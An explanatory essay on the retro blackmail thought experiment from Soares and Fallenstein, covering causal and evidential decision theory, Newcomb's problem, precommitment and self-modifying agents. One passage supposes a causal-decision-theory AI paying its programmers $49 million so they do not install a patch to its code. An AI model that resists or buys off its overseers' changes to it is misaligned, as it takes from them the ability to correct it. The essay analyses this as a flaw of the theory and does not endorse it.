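# Retro blackmail and why a causal decision theorist does not precommit against it

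## Causal decision theory, prediction and precommitment

Retro blackmail is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how agents should choose between actions. Soares and Fallenstein (2014) describe it in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*. A blackmailer obtains an artificial agent's original source code, the program as it stood before the agent could change itself. She threatens the agent only if she concludes from the code that it will pay. The agent, meanwhile, has a free opportunity to rewrite itself so that it would refuse.

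Under causal decision theory (CDT), one should choose the act whose causal effects have the highest expected utility. An agent that follows CDT turns down that opportunity to precommit, although taking it looks sensible. This is puzzling because the same agent will gladly precommit in other situations that look nearly identical. The difference lies in how CDT treats predictions, which is easiest to see in Newcomb's problem, an older puzzle about a predictor and two boxes.

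### Expected utility

An agent rarely knows for certain what an act will lead to, so decision theorists score acts by their expected utility. They list the ways the world might be (the "states") and put a number, the utility, on how much the agent values the outcome of the act in each state. Then they weight each number by how probable the state is if the agent performs the act, and add up the results. For an act A and states S₁ to Sₙ:

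EU(A) = P(S₁ if A) × U(A and S₁) + … + P(Sₙ if A) × U(A and Sₙ)

The agent should choose an act with the highest total.

Most of the trouble in this subject comes from the word "if". The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes a student deciding whether to study for an exam. She notices that not studying is more fun if she is going to pass and also if she is going to fail, so she decides not to study. She forgets that studying changes her chance of passing. Suppose that chance is 0.9 if she studies and 0.2 if she doesn't, and the utilities are 1 for a pass without fun, −8 for a fail without fun, 5 for a pass with fun and −2 for a fail with fun. Studying then has an expected utility of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1, and not studying has an expected utility of 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6, so she should study.

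Nobody disputes this verdict, but people disagree about cases where an act is correlated with a state it does not cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* uses a coin of unknown bias to illustrate correlation without causation. If the coin lands heads, you should raise your estimate of the probability that it will land heads next time. The first toss is evidence about the coin's bias, but it does not influence the second toss.

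### Two readings of "if"

Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the theory that one should choose the act on whose performance, taken as evidence, expected utility is highest. It uses ordinary conditional probability:

EU(A) = P(S₁ | A) × U(A and S₁) + … + P(Sₙ | A) × U(A and Sₙ)

Here P(S | A) is P(S and A) divided by P(A), so it is undefined if the agent is certain that it won't do A. In effect, an EDT agent imagines hearing that it has done A and asks how good that news would be.

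CDT has the same sum with a different probability in it:

EU(A) = P(S₁ | do(A)) × U(A and S₁) + … + P(Sₙ | do(A)) × U(A and Sₙ)

The "do" comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. P(S | do(A)) is the probability that S would hold if an outside intervention set the act to A without changing anything that the act does not cause. Philosophers have formulated the theory in other ways. Robert Stalnaker used the probability of the conditional "if I were to do A, S would obtain", and David Lewis averaged over hypotheses about what depends causally on the agent's act. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the versions make equivalent recommendations whenever a case meets their background assumptions, so Pearl's version is sufficient here.

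Pearl's method uses a causal graph, a diagram with a node for each variable and an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. To evaluate an act, a causal decision theorist cuts every arrow into the act's node, sets the node to that act, and recalculates the probabilities of all variables downstream of it. The other variables keep their probabilities.

CDT differs from EDT in that it cuts the arrows into the node for the agent's act. Those arrows represent whatever normally leads the agent to act as it does, such as its desires or its code. If they are left in place, supposing a different act means inferring that the agent had different desires or code, along with anything else those would have caused. In the coin example, the bias has an arrow to each toss. Setting the first toss to heads by hand cuts its link to the bias, so the second toss keeps its old probability. In the exam example,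 an arrow runs from studying to passing. Cutting the arrows into studying leaves that one in place, so the CDT student studies.

Soares and Fallenstein object that CDT doesn't specify how to draw the causal graph it needs. They argue that an accurate description of a computer contains a great many transistors but no single item labelled "the agent's act", and that the boundary of the act is even harder to draw when a program runs on several machines at once.

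### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb invented Newcomb's problem, and Nozick (1969) introduced it to philosophers in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice*. An agent faces two boxes. The transparent box holds $1,000, and the opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). Earlier, a reliable predictor forecast the choice. She put the million in the opaque box if she expected the agent to one-box, and left it empty if she expected the agent to two-box. She has now gone away, and the agent knows all of this.

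| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, work the sums for a predictor who is right 99% of the time, with dollars standing in for utility. For an EDT agent, taking one box is strong evidence that the million is there:

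- One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- Both boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

The EDT agent takes one box, by a wide margin.

The CDT agent starts from a causal graph in which its predisposition affects both its act and the prediction. The prediction affects the contents of the opaque box, and the contents and the act both affect the payout. Intervening on the act removes the link from predisposition to act. Since the act affects only the payout, the intervention does not change p, the probability that the million is in the box.

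- One box: p × $1,000,000
- Both boxes: p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000 = p × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Two-boxing yields exactly $1,000 more than one-boxing whatever p is. The 99% enters the calculation only to the extent that it helped the agent settle on a value for p.

Two-boxers often make the same argument without probabilities. One act dominates another if it is at least as good in every state and better in at least one. In the table, if the opaque box contains the million, taking both boxes yields $1,001,000 and taking only the opaque box yields $1,000,000. If the opaque box is empty, the payoffs are $1,000 and nothing. Two-boxers conclude that the agent should take both. The exam student also reasoned by dominance, but she went wrong because her act affected which state she would end up in. Here the agent's act has no such effect, because the opaque box was filled or left empty before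 the agent chose.

*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* adds a variant of the argument, which goes back to Nozick. Suppose a friend has seen inside the opaque box and can signal which choice would pay you more. Whatever she has seen, she will signal that you should take both boxes. You already know what this better-informed person would advise, so it is hard to see why you should wait for her signal or do anything else.

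One-boxers reply that people who take one box nearly always leave with a million, while those who take two nearly always leave with a thousand. Philosophers have argued about this for over fifty years without approaching a consensus. The CDT agent takes both boxes because it holds the prediction fixed while it compares its options, and this reasoning matters more for retro blackmail than who is right about the boxes. Decision theorists call a problem "Newcomblike" when something outside the agent, such as a prediction, correlates with the agent's choice without being an effect of it.

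### Predicting a program

Predicting a human's choice requires a demon or a being from another planet, but a deterministic computer program can be predicted by simulation. It gives the same output whenever it gets the same input, so anyone with a copy of its source code can run it on a description of the situation and observe the output.

She can also read the code and reason about it. In the CDT calculation above, taking both boxes had the higher expected utility whatever the value of p. Someone who can tell from the code that a program maximises expected utility by the causal formula therefore knows, without running it, that it will take both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares observe that a predictor who can follow the argument of Carl, their imaginary CDT agent, will leave the box empty. Carl can follow the argument too, so his own value for p should be close to zero.

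They compare the link between program and prediction to the link between two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. If both work properly and add 6288 and 1048, both will show 7336. Neither display causes the other. They match because the calculators are computing the same sum, even if the two machines work quite differently inside. Computations can be called "logically dependent" when their outputs must match or vary together although neither causes the other. An ordinary causal graph has no arrow for this relation. Updateless decision theory (UDT) and functional decision theory (FDT), two rivals of CDT, differ from it largely in letting the agent take logical dependence into account.

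The match needn't be exact. A cosmic ray might strike one calculator, a predictor's model of the program might contain errors, or the program might make some choices at random. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that such noise weakens the connection without removing it. Nozick's original predictor was only "almost certainly" right. Soares and Fallenstein also count as Newcomblike a more everyday case, in which an AI system deals with its own programmers, who know its inner workings well enough to predict its choices with 90% accuracy.

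Lowering the predictor's accuracy shrinks the gap between the EDT agent's expected values for one-boxing and two-boxing. At 95% accuracy, they are $950,000 and $51,000. With the standard prizes and a predictor equally reliable about both kinds of chooser, the EDT agent prefers one-boxing as long as accuracy is above 50.05%. For the CDT agent, two-boxing is worth $1,000 more at any accuracy.

### Binding oneself in advance

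So far, the agent has faced the boxes after the prediction was made. Suppose instead that it learns about the problem the day before, when the predictor has not yet examined it, and that it can precommit. To precommit is to take a step now that fixes what the agent will do later. Resolving to take one box doesn't qualify if the agent can reconsider once it is in the room. Schwarz, in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, uses a stricter standard, on which binding yourself means turning your future self into an automaton that carries out the plan without making any decision.

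Humans have trouble meeting that standard, but a program can sometimes meet it by editing a file. An agent self-modifies when it changes its own code, and the change might be a single rule ("in front of these boxes, take only the opaque one") or a whole new way of making decisions. A program that does this has precommitted in Schwarz's sense, provided that it can't later undo the edit.

A CDT agent given this chance a day ahead takes it. The act being evaluated is now the binding, and the causal graph has an arrow from that act to the prediction, because the predictor will examine the agent after it has chosen whether to bind itself. Intervening on the binding therefore changes the prediction and, through it, the contents of the box. If the agent binds itself to taking one box, the million is there with probability 0.99, and the expected payoff is $990,000. If it doesn't, it will take both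 boxes the next day, and the predictor will very probably foresee that. The million is then there with probability 0.01, and the expected payoff is $11,000.

The CDT agent reaches the same figures as the EDT agent did earlier, but by causal reasoning alone. It would pay up to $979,000 to bind itself to taking one box, even though it knows that without the commitment, once in front of the boxes, it would reason that taking both would gain it an extra $1,000.

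Staunch two-boxers accept that you should commit yourself to one-boxing before the prediction if you can. Schwarz, who thinks that an agent can't rationally decide to one-box, calls this "uncontroversial". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar position, on which it is rational to cultivate a disposition to take one box even though taking one box is irrational. These judgments are consistent from the causal point of view, because preparing for the prediction and choosing after it are different acts with different effects.

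Yudkowsky and Soares compare two offers to show that the CDT agent's motive for precommitting is strictly causal. The agent will make a binding promise to take one box, because the promise makes it more likely that the box contains a million dollars. In the second case, smoking is harmless, but a lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer. The agent is offered a binding promise never to smoke, which would take effect before the cancer spreads. It refuses because it would give up the pleasure of smoking without affecting the lesion.

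The chance to bind itself before the prediction is therefore not enough to make a CDT agent precommit. Suppose the predictor scans the agent on Monday, the agent can bind itself on Tuesday, and the predictor makes her forecast on Wednesday using only Monday's scan. The agent's choice on Tuesday comes before the forecast but has no causal effect on it, even if the predictor can work out from the scan how the agent would respond to Tuesday's offer. Binding itself would leave p unchanged, and a promise to take one box costs $1,000 whatever the value of p, so the CDT agent declines.

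## Blackmail by a predictor, and when a causal agent guards against it

A predictor as skilled as the one in Newcomb's problem could use her forecasts to decide whom to threaten rather than whom to reward. A blackmailer gains nothing from a victim who won't pay, and carrying out the threat may hurt the blackmailer too, so she wants to know in advance who will give in. Soares and Fallenstein describe such a case, which they call "counterfactual blackmail", and later change its timing to get retro blackmail.

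The victim is an AI system that has grown rich on the stock market. A researcher known for her honesty and for predicting how AI systems behave in simple thought experiments gets hold of its source code, which lets her predict this agent perfectly. She has also written a computer virus that would crash the market, costing her and the agent at least $150 million each. Once deployed, the virus stays dormant for a day, and it can be stopped only if the agent wires her $100 million within that day. After deploying it, she would send the agent a message that proves she has done so and demands the money. She is very averse to risk, so she deploys the virus only if she is quite sure that the agent will pay.

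In millions of dollars, and taking the damage to be exactly 150, the possible outcomes are:

| | Agent | Researcher |
|---|---|---|
| No virus | 0 | 0 |
| Virus, and the agent pays | −100 | +100 |
| Virus, and the agent refuses | −150 | −150 |

The victim of an ordinary blackmailer may suspect that the blackmailer is bluffing, since carrying out the threat after a refusal would gain her nothing, or that she will demand more later. This agent has neither doubt, because the virus activates by itself and the researcher is honest. *Factors of extortion scenarios*, an essay on what makes extortion succeed, describes extortion as mutual prediction, in which the extortionist makes no threat if he expects the victim to refuse, and the victim is more inclined to give in if he expects the extortionist to follow through. The virus removes any doubt about the follow-through, so the outcome depends on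 what the researcher expects the agent to do.

### Where the case comes from

Soares and Fallenstein wrote *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, which published it as technical report 2014–7. MIRI's announcement of 16 December 2014, *New report*, lists it as the second of six reports on the institute's research agenda. Soares and Fallenstein wanted to show that people who build very capable AI systems need a better theory of decision-making than the standard ones. For this reason, the victim is a program, and they care that somebody could exploit a flaw in how it decides.

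Soares and Fallenstein posted the paper on arXiv on 7 July 2015, as an extended version of a paper for that year's conference on artificial general intelligence in Berlin. The conference paper, *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015), is much shorter, at ten pages. In it, they leave out the blackmail cases and argue against CDT using a prisoner's dilemma between two identical programs. Yudkowsky and Soares later used a similar blackmail case, "mechanical blackmail", to argue for FDT.

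The longer paper also contains an "evidential blackmail", in which a researcher finds out whether a scandal is about to cost an agent $150 million. She asks the agent for $100 million only if either there is no scandal and she predicts that it will pay, or there is a scandal and she predicts that it will refuse. An EDT agent pays because paying is evidence that there is no scandal, whereas a CDT agent refuses because paying cannot prevent a scandal that has already happened. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (Casper, 2020) discusses a later problem with the same structure, called "XOR blackmail".

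### How sure the blackmailer has to be

Back in counterfactual blackmail, let q be the probability, by the researcher's lights, that the agent will pay if she deploys the virus. If she cares only about expected money, deploying it is worth, in millions:

q × 100 + (1 − q) × (−150) = 250q − 150

This is positive only if q is greater than 0.6. Soares and Fallenstein don't state this threshold, but it follows from their payoffs. At q = 0.5 the researcher expects to lose $25 million, and at q = 0.9 she expects to gain $75 million.

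A risk-averse researcher needs q to be higher than 0.6, and how much higher depends on her wealth and her attitude to losing it. Suppose she has $200 million and values money by its logarithm, so that every doubling of her wealth is worth the same to her. If the agent pays, she ends up with $300 million, and if it refuses, she ends up with $50 million. She needs q to be above about 0.77. If she starts with only $151 million, a refusal would leave her with $1 million, and she needs q to be above about 0.91.

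With a perfect predictor and a deterministic program, q is either 0 or 1, so the exact threshold matters only if the agent chooses at random. An agent that would toss a coin when it received the demand, and pay on heads, would be safe from this researcher as long as she couldn't foresee the toss. A 40% chance of refusal is enough to leave a risk-neutral blackmailer with nothing to gain, and the researcher with $200 million and logarithmic utility would give up at about 23%. So an agent can deter her without being certain to refuse, but it needs a large enough chance of refusing once the virus is out, and a CDT agent would certainly pay.

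### Why the causal agent pays

When the message arrives, the CDT agent compares two acts. Paying costs $100 million and refusing costs $150 million, so it pays.

As in Newcomb's problem, the causal agent holds the prediction fixed while it compares its options. But in Newcomb's problem it doesn't know what the opaque box contains, whereas here it has proof that the virus has been released.

That proof also makes an EDT agent pay. In Newcomb's problem, taking one box is evidence that the million is there, but once the agent has seen the virus, refusing to pay can't be evidence that there is no virus. Soares and Fallenstein point out that CDT and EDT both select the act that is best given what the agent has observed. Casper describes a matching version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent. CDT and EDT agents would take both boxes if they saw the million, so the predictor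 never puts it there for either.

The researcher can tell from the CDT agent's code that it will pay, so she deploys the virus and collects $100 million. If she had seen that the agent would refuse, she would not have deployed the virus, and the agent would have lost nothing.

Soares and Fallenstein conclude that paying is wrong here, since a disposition to refuse would have kept the virus from being a problem. They imagine the CDT agent lamenting that the virus is out, then paying because refusing would be even worse. The agent can agree that agents who refuse do better than agents who pay, and that it would have been better off as an agent who refuses, but it doesn't think refusing now would change the researcher's earlier prediction.

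CDT doesn't tell an agent to give in to every threat, however, because the agent counts any bad effects that paying would have later. *Factors of extortion scenarios* notes that giving in can cost far more than the sum demanded if it makes further threats more likely. Suppose paying the researcher would bring on one more demand for $100 million with probability r, and the agent would pay that one too. Paying now then costs $(100 + 100r) million in expectation, while refusing costs $150 million, so the agent should refuse if r is above 0.5. This is the usual argument for not paying ransoms, and it doesn't require a predictor. Counterfactual blackmail involves a single demand and no effects on later blackmailers, so this argument doesn't apply to it.

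### Binding itself before the theft

The agent can guard against the blackmail if it is warned in time. Suppose it learns that the researcher will steal its code tomorrow, and it can rewrite itself today to refuse her demand. This act comes early enough to affect the prediction, and through it the virus, just as binding itself the day before Newcomb's problem would affect what is in the boxes.

If the virus comes, an agent that hasn't bound itself will pay and lose 100, while a bound agent will refuse and lose 150. The value of binding, in millions, is therefore:

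100 × P(virus | do(don't bind)) − 150 × P(virus | do(bind))

With a perfect predictor, the first probability is 1 and the second is 0, so binding is worth $100 million, and the CDT agent would pay any price below that. By its own calculation, it would be right to pay $99 million today for the ability to refuse a demand for $100 million tomorrow, because otherwise it would certainly pay the $100 million.

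Soares and Fallenstein say that if someone is about to steal a CDT agent's code, the agent will pay for the chance to commit itself to refusing. They cite the philosopher Simon Burgess for the general point that CDT agents will pay to precommit. In *The Newcomb Problem* (2004), Burgess divides Newcomb's problem into two stages, before and after the predictor gains the information for her forecast. Burgess thinks the evidence "unequivocally" supports taking both boxes, but that an agent still in the first stage should commit itself to taking one.

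In counterfactual blackmail, the first stage ends when the researcher takes the code, because later edits don't reach her copy.

The same reasoning applies to whoever writes the program. Soares and Fallenstein observe that someone using CDT to choose what kind of agent to place in this situation will choose one that refuses, even though under CDT an agent already facing the virus should pay. Casper judges a decision theory by whether a utility maximiser would want to precommit to using it, and CDT fails that test here.

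The agent has reason to bind itself even if it isn't certain that the researcher will take its code. A 1% chance of theft makes binding worth $1 million, and if binding is free and has no other drawbacks, any chance of theft is enough to justify it.

Binding can also be worthwhile when the researcher's predictions are imperfect. If she is right 90% of the time about both kinds of agent and deploys the virus whenever she predicts payment, an unbound agent faces the virus with probability 0.9 and a bound agent with probability 0.1. Binding is then worth $100 million × 0.9 − $150 million × 0.1 = $75 million. This value falls as she becomes less accurate and reaches zero at 60%. Below that, she mistakenly deploys the virus against so many refusers that the agent would do better to remain a payer.

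The blackmailer's caution matters more than her accuracy. A reckless blackmailer who deployed the virus regardless of the agent's code would make both probabilities 1, and binding would then be worth −$50 million, because the agent would lose $150 million instead of $100 million. If the agent isn't sure whether the blackmailer is reckless, and d is the probability that she is, then binding is worth $(100 − 150d) million. The CDT agent should still bind itself as long as d is less than two thirds. Precommitting to refuse is therefore a gamble that the prospect of refusal would stop the blackmailer, and Soares and Fallenstein make it a safe one by stipulating that she is risk-averse.

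The edit also has to be irreversible, or the researcher would see from the code that the agent would undo it once the virus was out. Even an irreversible edit changes her prediction only if the copy she reads contains it, and in retro blackmail her copy does not.

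## Retro blackmail and why a causal agent declines protection

In retro blackmail, the researcher reads the agent's original source code, so her copy lacks any change the agent has since made to itself. Soares and Fallenstein keep the virus, the $100 million demand and the honest, cautious blackmailer of counterfactual blackmail. They add a chance for the agent to protect itself, which comes after the researcher has the code and before she decides whether to deploy the virus. The events run in this order:

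1. The researcher acquires the agent's original source code.
2. The agent, which knows the whole situation, may apply the patch, a free and permanent edit that would make it refuse every demand of this kind.
3. The researcher predicts from the original code whether the agent will pay. To do that, she has to work out whether a program with this code would patch itself at step 2.
4. She deploys the virus and sends her demand if she is confident that the agent will pay. Otherwise she does nothing.
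5. If the virus is out, an unpatched agent can pay and lose $100 million, or refuse and lose $150 million. A patched agent has to refuse.

The researcher either runs the agent's original program or reasons about it, and never looks at the agent as it is after step 2. Either way, she is studying a "predicted instance" of the agent, which does whatever the real agent does because she is a perfect predictor.

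Soares and Fallenstein think the agent should clearly apply the patch. If its original code leads it to patch itself, the researcher will discover this at step 3 and leave it alone. The agent then never has to refuse anything, and it loses nothing by applying the patch. A CDT agent could apply the patch but chooses not to.

### The causal calculation

At step 2, the agent is choosing between patching and not patching, and it doesn't know for certain what the predicted instance does. In millions of dollars, the outcomes for the agent are:

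| | Predicted instance patches | Predicted instance doesn't patch |
|---|---|---|
| Agent patches | 0 | −150 |
| Agent doesn't patch | 0 | −100 |

The researcher deploys the virus only if the predicted instance doesn't patch, because she then expects payment rather than a refusal. If she deploys it, a patched agent refuses and loses 150, while an unpatched one pays 100.

Let q now be the probability, by the agent's lights, that the predicted instance patches. In the causal graph, the original code has one arrow to the agent's choice at step 2 and another to the predicted instance's choice. To evaluate patching, CDT cuts the first arrow and leaves the second in place. *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory* describes the same cut in Newcomb's problem, where it separates the agent's act from its source code, and so from the earlier version of that code which the predictor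 saw. After the cut, the predicted instance does whatever it was going to do anyway, and q is the same for both acts:

- Patch: q × 0 + (1 − q) × (−150) = −150(1 − q)
- Don't patch: q × 0 + (1 − q) × (−100) = −100(1 − q)

Patching is worse by 50(1 − q), which is never negative. Soares and Fallenstein argue the point in words, without using q, but these sums follow from their payoffs. For three values of q, they come to:

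| q | Patch | Don't patch | Cost of patching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −150 | −100 | 50 |
| 0.2 | −120 | −80 | 40 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In Soares and Fallenstein's version, the agent reasons that its own choice makes no difference if the predicted instance patches. If that instance doesn't patch, the agent expects to face the virus whatever it does, so it prefers to remain free to pay. This is a dominance argument like the one for taking both boxes, but slightly weaker. Taking both boxes gains $1,000 in either state, whereas leaving the patch off helps the agent only if the predicted instance leaves it off too.

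The same agent was willing to bind itself before an ordinary theft because binding lowered the probability of the virus from 1 to 0. Here that probability is 1 − q whether or not the agent patches itself, so the same formula gives binding a value of −50(1 − q). At q = 0, this equals the value of binding against a reckless blackmailer. The researcher in retro blackmail is not reckless, but the values match because the calculation counts only causal effects, and the patch has no causal effect on what she does.

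The CDT agent may know that its choice will match the predicted instance's choice. But the original code is like the lesion in the smoking example. It causes both the agent's choice and the researcher's prediction, and the patch doesn't change that code.

The agent would also decline a weaker edit that made it refuse to pay with probability x if the virus came. This edit would cost $50x(1 − q) million, where q is the chance that the researcher leaves the agent alone. At x = 0.4, the edit would deter a risk-neutral blackmailer if the original code led the agent to install it. But for a CDT agent that expects the virus, it costs $20 million and brings no benefit.

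The agent also does not need to be under threat already. Soares and Fallenstein imagine an agent thinking ahead about a blackmailer it may meet one day. If the chance of meeting her is 1% and q is 0, the patch has an expected cost of $500,000. With the same 1% chance of an ordinary theft, binding itself was worth $1 million.

### Paying to stay unpatched

A CDT agent expects the patch to lose it money, so it will pay to avoid it. Soares and Fallenstein note that the amount depends on how likely the agent thinks it is that its simulated copy would also avoid the patch. If the agent is certain of this (q = 0), they say, it would pay $49 million. Its break-even price is then $50 million, so by its own estimate, paying $49 million leaves it $1 million better off. At q = 0.2, it would pay anything below $40 million.

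Suppose the agent's programmers have heard about the researcher and will install the patch overnight unless the agent pays them $49 million not to. The CDT agent expects to lose $150 million if they install it. If it pays them, it expects to lose $49 million now and $100 million to the researcher, a total of $149 million, so it pays. The researcher can tell from the original code that the agent will do this, so she deploys the virus, and the agent loses $149 million. If its original code had made it let the programmers install the patch, it would have lost nothing.

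The agent has the same preferences and faces the same payoffs as in counterfactual blackmail, where it would pay $99 million for the ability to refuse. Here the agent would pay to avoid having that ability, only because the researcher reads a different version of its code.

A smaller demand makes this worse. If the virus does damage L and the researcher demands D, the patch costs the CDT agent (L − D)(1 − q). With the damage at $150 million and a demand of only $1 million, an agent that expects the virus would pay almost $149 million to keep the option of giving in. This makes sense from the agent's point of view, since giving in is much cheaper than suffering the damage. But the researcher demands the money only because she knows that the agent will keep that option.

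### A prediction that confirms itself

An agent that knows its own decision theory can't settle on just any value of q. If it starts with q = 0.2, it calculates that it should not patch. The predicted instance runs the same code on the same description of the situation, so it also starts with q = 0.2 and decides not to patch. The agent can work this out, and it should then lower q to 0. The same happens from any starting value below 1.

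At q = 0 the agent still calculates that it should not patch, so it has no reason to revise its belief again. The researcher goes through the same steps, concludes that the agent will remain unpatched and pay, and deploys the virus. The agent expected the virus to come whatever it did, so nothing that happens gives it reason to think it has made a mistake. Soares and Fallenstein say that the probability of the copy avoiding the patch "could consistently be 1", depending on how the causal graph is constructed.

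They don't work through another consistent possibility, in which the agent is certain that the predicted instance patches. Then q is 1, both acts have an expected utility of 0, and CDT permits either. If the original code happens to break ties in favour of patching, the predicted instance does patch, so the agent's certainty is correct and the researcher leaves the agent alone. A CDT agent can therefore face retro blackmail without losing anything or departing from CDT.

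A small change upsets this, however. At q = 0.99 the patch has an expected cost of $500,000, so the agent declines it. The predicted instance declines it for the same reason, and q drops to 0. A one-dollar charge for the patch would have the same effect even if the agent were completely certain, because the two acts would no longer tie.

An imperfect predictor rules out the good outcome. Suppose the researcher is right 90% of the time about both kinds of agent and deploys the virus whenever she predicts payment. Even if the predicted instance is certain to patch, there is a 10% chance that she wrongly predicts payment and deploys the virus. The CDT agent treats this 10% as fixed, so patching has an expected cost of 0.1 × $50 million = $5 million, and it declines. It therefore stays unpatched and pays if the virus is deployed. The researcher predicts this with probability 0.9, so the agent's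 expected loss is $90 million. An agent that reliably patched itself would face the virus with probability 0.1 and have an expected loss of $15 million.

Rewarding the agent for patching would help. With a perfect predictor and a $1 million bonus for applying the patch, the agent would apply it whenever 50(1 − q) is less than 1, that is, when q is above 0.98. It would no longer need to be certain that the predicted instance patches, and its belief that the instance does so would be self-confirming. But q = 0 would also still be self-confirming, because the agent would expect to lose $50 million by patching, far more than the bonus. Only a bonus of more than $50 million would make a CDT agent patch at every value of q. The researcher would then have no reason to deploy the virus, and the agent would keep the bonus.

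### Two instances, one conclusion

Soares and Fallenstein set the causal agent's reasoning beside a line of reasoning that they would like a decision theory to capture. The agent begins with the same facts, but it notes that the predicted instance will also consider the patch and, being an instance of the same agent, will reach the same conclusion. If the agent patches, so does the instance, and the researcher leaves it alone. If the agent doesn't patch, neither does the instance, and the agent pays up:

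- Patch: 0
- Don't patch: −100

The agent applies the patch, relying only on the logical dependence between two runs of the same program. It doesn't claim to cause the researcher's prediction, and it needn't wonder whether it is the researcher's simulation.

In the table of outcomes, this agent compares the top left cell with the bottom right one. The CDT agent compares the two cells in each column, so it also considers cases where the agent and the predicted instance choose differently. Soares and Fallenstein object to the corresponding step in a prisoner's dilemma between identical programs. There, causal reasoning considers scenarios in which one program cooperates and the other defects, which is impossible for identical deterministic programs.

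The same objection applies with some force to retro blackmail because the −150 is in one of those cells. With a deterministic program and a perfect predictor, an agent that patches itself never faces the virus. The CDT agent pays $100 million to avoid a $150 million loss that it could not have suffered.

This depends on the two instances having the same information. Suppose the real agent patched itself only because of a tip it received at step 2, which the researcher didn't know about. Her predicted instance wouldn't have the tip and wouldn't patch, so she would deploy the virus, and the real agent would lose $150 million. Soares and Fallenstein rule this out by making the researcher a perfect predictor.

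A defender of CDT can also reply that impossibility counts against both lines of reasoning. A reader commenting on *Can you control the past?*, an essay on decision theory, considers two identical deterministic programs that both defect. The reader points out that "both cooperate" was no more possible than "one cooperates and the other defects", because the copied program allows only one outcome. By the same argument, if the agent's code will in fact decline the patch, the top left cell of the table is as impossible as the top right one.

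I think this reply shows that the objection from impossibility can't settle the matter alone.

To compare a deterministic program's options, we have to imagine it doing something it won't do and decide what else to change. CDT changes the act and its effects, while the rival reasoning changes the program's output wherever somebody computes it, including in the researcher's prediction. Soares and Fallenstein admit that nobody has a satisfactory general theory of what to change. In retro blackmail, though, the researcher's instance runs the agent's own code, so it is easy to see what has to change.

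The agent is free to patch itself at step 2, but it declines because it calculates that the patch would come too late to do any good. On Soares and Fallenstein's account it isn't too late, since the researcher could deduce from the original code that the agent is the type that would patch itself.

### When the researcher takes the code

Soares and Fallenstein say that an agent which started out with CDT would decline the patch even if it got the chance before the researcher had accessed the original code. So on their account, the agent doesn't decline just because the researcher takes the code at step 1 and the patch is offered at step 2. In counterfactual blackmail, by contrast, an earlier warning does solve the problem.

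Suppose the programmers keep the original code in an archive. The agent can patch itself on Monday, and on Wednesday the researcher breaks into the archive and copies the code. The patch would change the running program but not the archive, so it would have no effect on what the researcher reads, even though it would come two days before the theft. The agent therefore does the same calculation as before, with the same q, and declines the patch.

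What matters to a CDT agent is whether the edit gets into the copy that the researcher reads:

| Code the researcher reads | When the agent can patch | Does the patch affect her prediction? | CDT agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The code as it stands when she takes it | Before she takes it | Yes | Patches |
| The code as it stands when she takes it | After she takes it | No | Declines |
| The original code | Before she takes it | No | Declines |
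| The original code | After she takes it | No | Declines |

Replacing the archived code with a patched version before Wednesday would causally affect the researcher's prediction. A CDT agent that otherwise expects to pay her $100 million would therefore spend nearly that much to replace the code if it could. Yet it won't accept a free edit to itself, even though that edit would protect it just as well if its original code led it to accept.

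The agent cannot change this, however early it acts, because Soares and Fallenstein say that the copy's behaviour is causally disconnected from the agent's at "any time at or after the agent's inception". The programmers who wrote the original code were the last people who could causally affect it.

A reader of *Can you control the past?* makes the same point about two CDT believers who discuss Newcomb's problem and commit to one-boxing. They would still take both boxes if the predictor made her forecast before their conversation, even if she could foresee its outcome.

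The agent might not know which version of its code a future blackmailer will read. Let s be the probability that she reads the current code, and suppose the patch would make the agent refuse her in either case. Patching is then worth 100s − 50(1 − s)(1 − q), in millions. This value is lowest at q = 0, where it equals 150s − 50, so if s is above one third, a CDT agent patches itself whatever it believes about the predicted instance. The predicted instance is just as unsure which version the blackmailer will read and patches too, so a researcher who reads the original code will also leave the agent alone. Guarding against ordinary blackmail therefore also protects the agent from retro blackmail.

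This works only if the agent has to choose between refusing every blackmailer and refusing none. If a CDT agent will be able to tell which version of its code a blackmailer has read, it prefers a narrower edit that makes it refuse a blackmailer who has read the edited code but leaves it free to pay one who has read the original.

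## What a causal agent would change itself into

A CDT agent values a change to its own code by what the change would cause. The distinction between blackmailers who have read the new code and those who have read the old therefore arises whenever the agent considers rewriting itself, even if no one is threatening it.

An edit can make a difference in two ways. It changes what the agent does later, and it may change what others do, because they read the edited code or run copies of it. If everyone else's behaviour stays fixed, changing the agent's later acts can't help, since an unedited CDT agent would already have picked the act with the best effects. So the edit pays only if the response of others is worth more than the change of conduct costs. For a 99% accurate predictor in Newcomb's problem, and for a perfect one in the blackmail cases, the figures divide up like this:

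| Situation | New conduct alone | Response of others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem, predictor reads the edited code | −$1,000 | +$980,000 | +$979,000 |
| Newcomb's problem, predictor reads the old code | −$1,000 | 0 | −$1,000 |
| Blackmailer reads the edited code | −$50 million | +$150 million | +$100 million |
| Blackmailer reads the old code, agent expects the virus | −$50 million | 0 | −$50 million |

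### A prisoner's dilemma against a copy

Soares and Fallenstein show both attitudes in a single story. In a prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 2, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. The players here are a self-modifying CDT agent and its exact copy, and each cares only about its own payoff. There are four steps:

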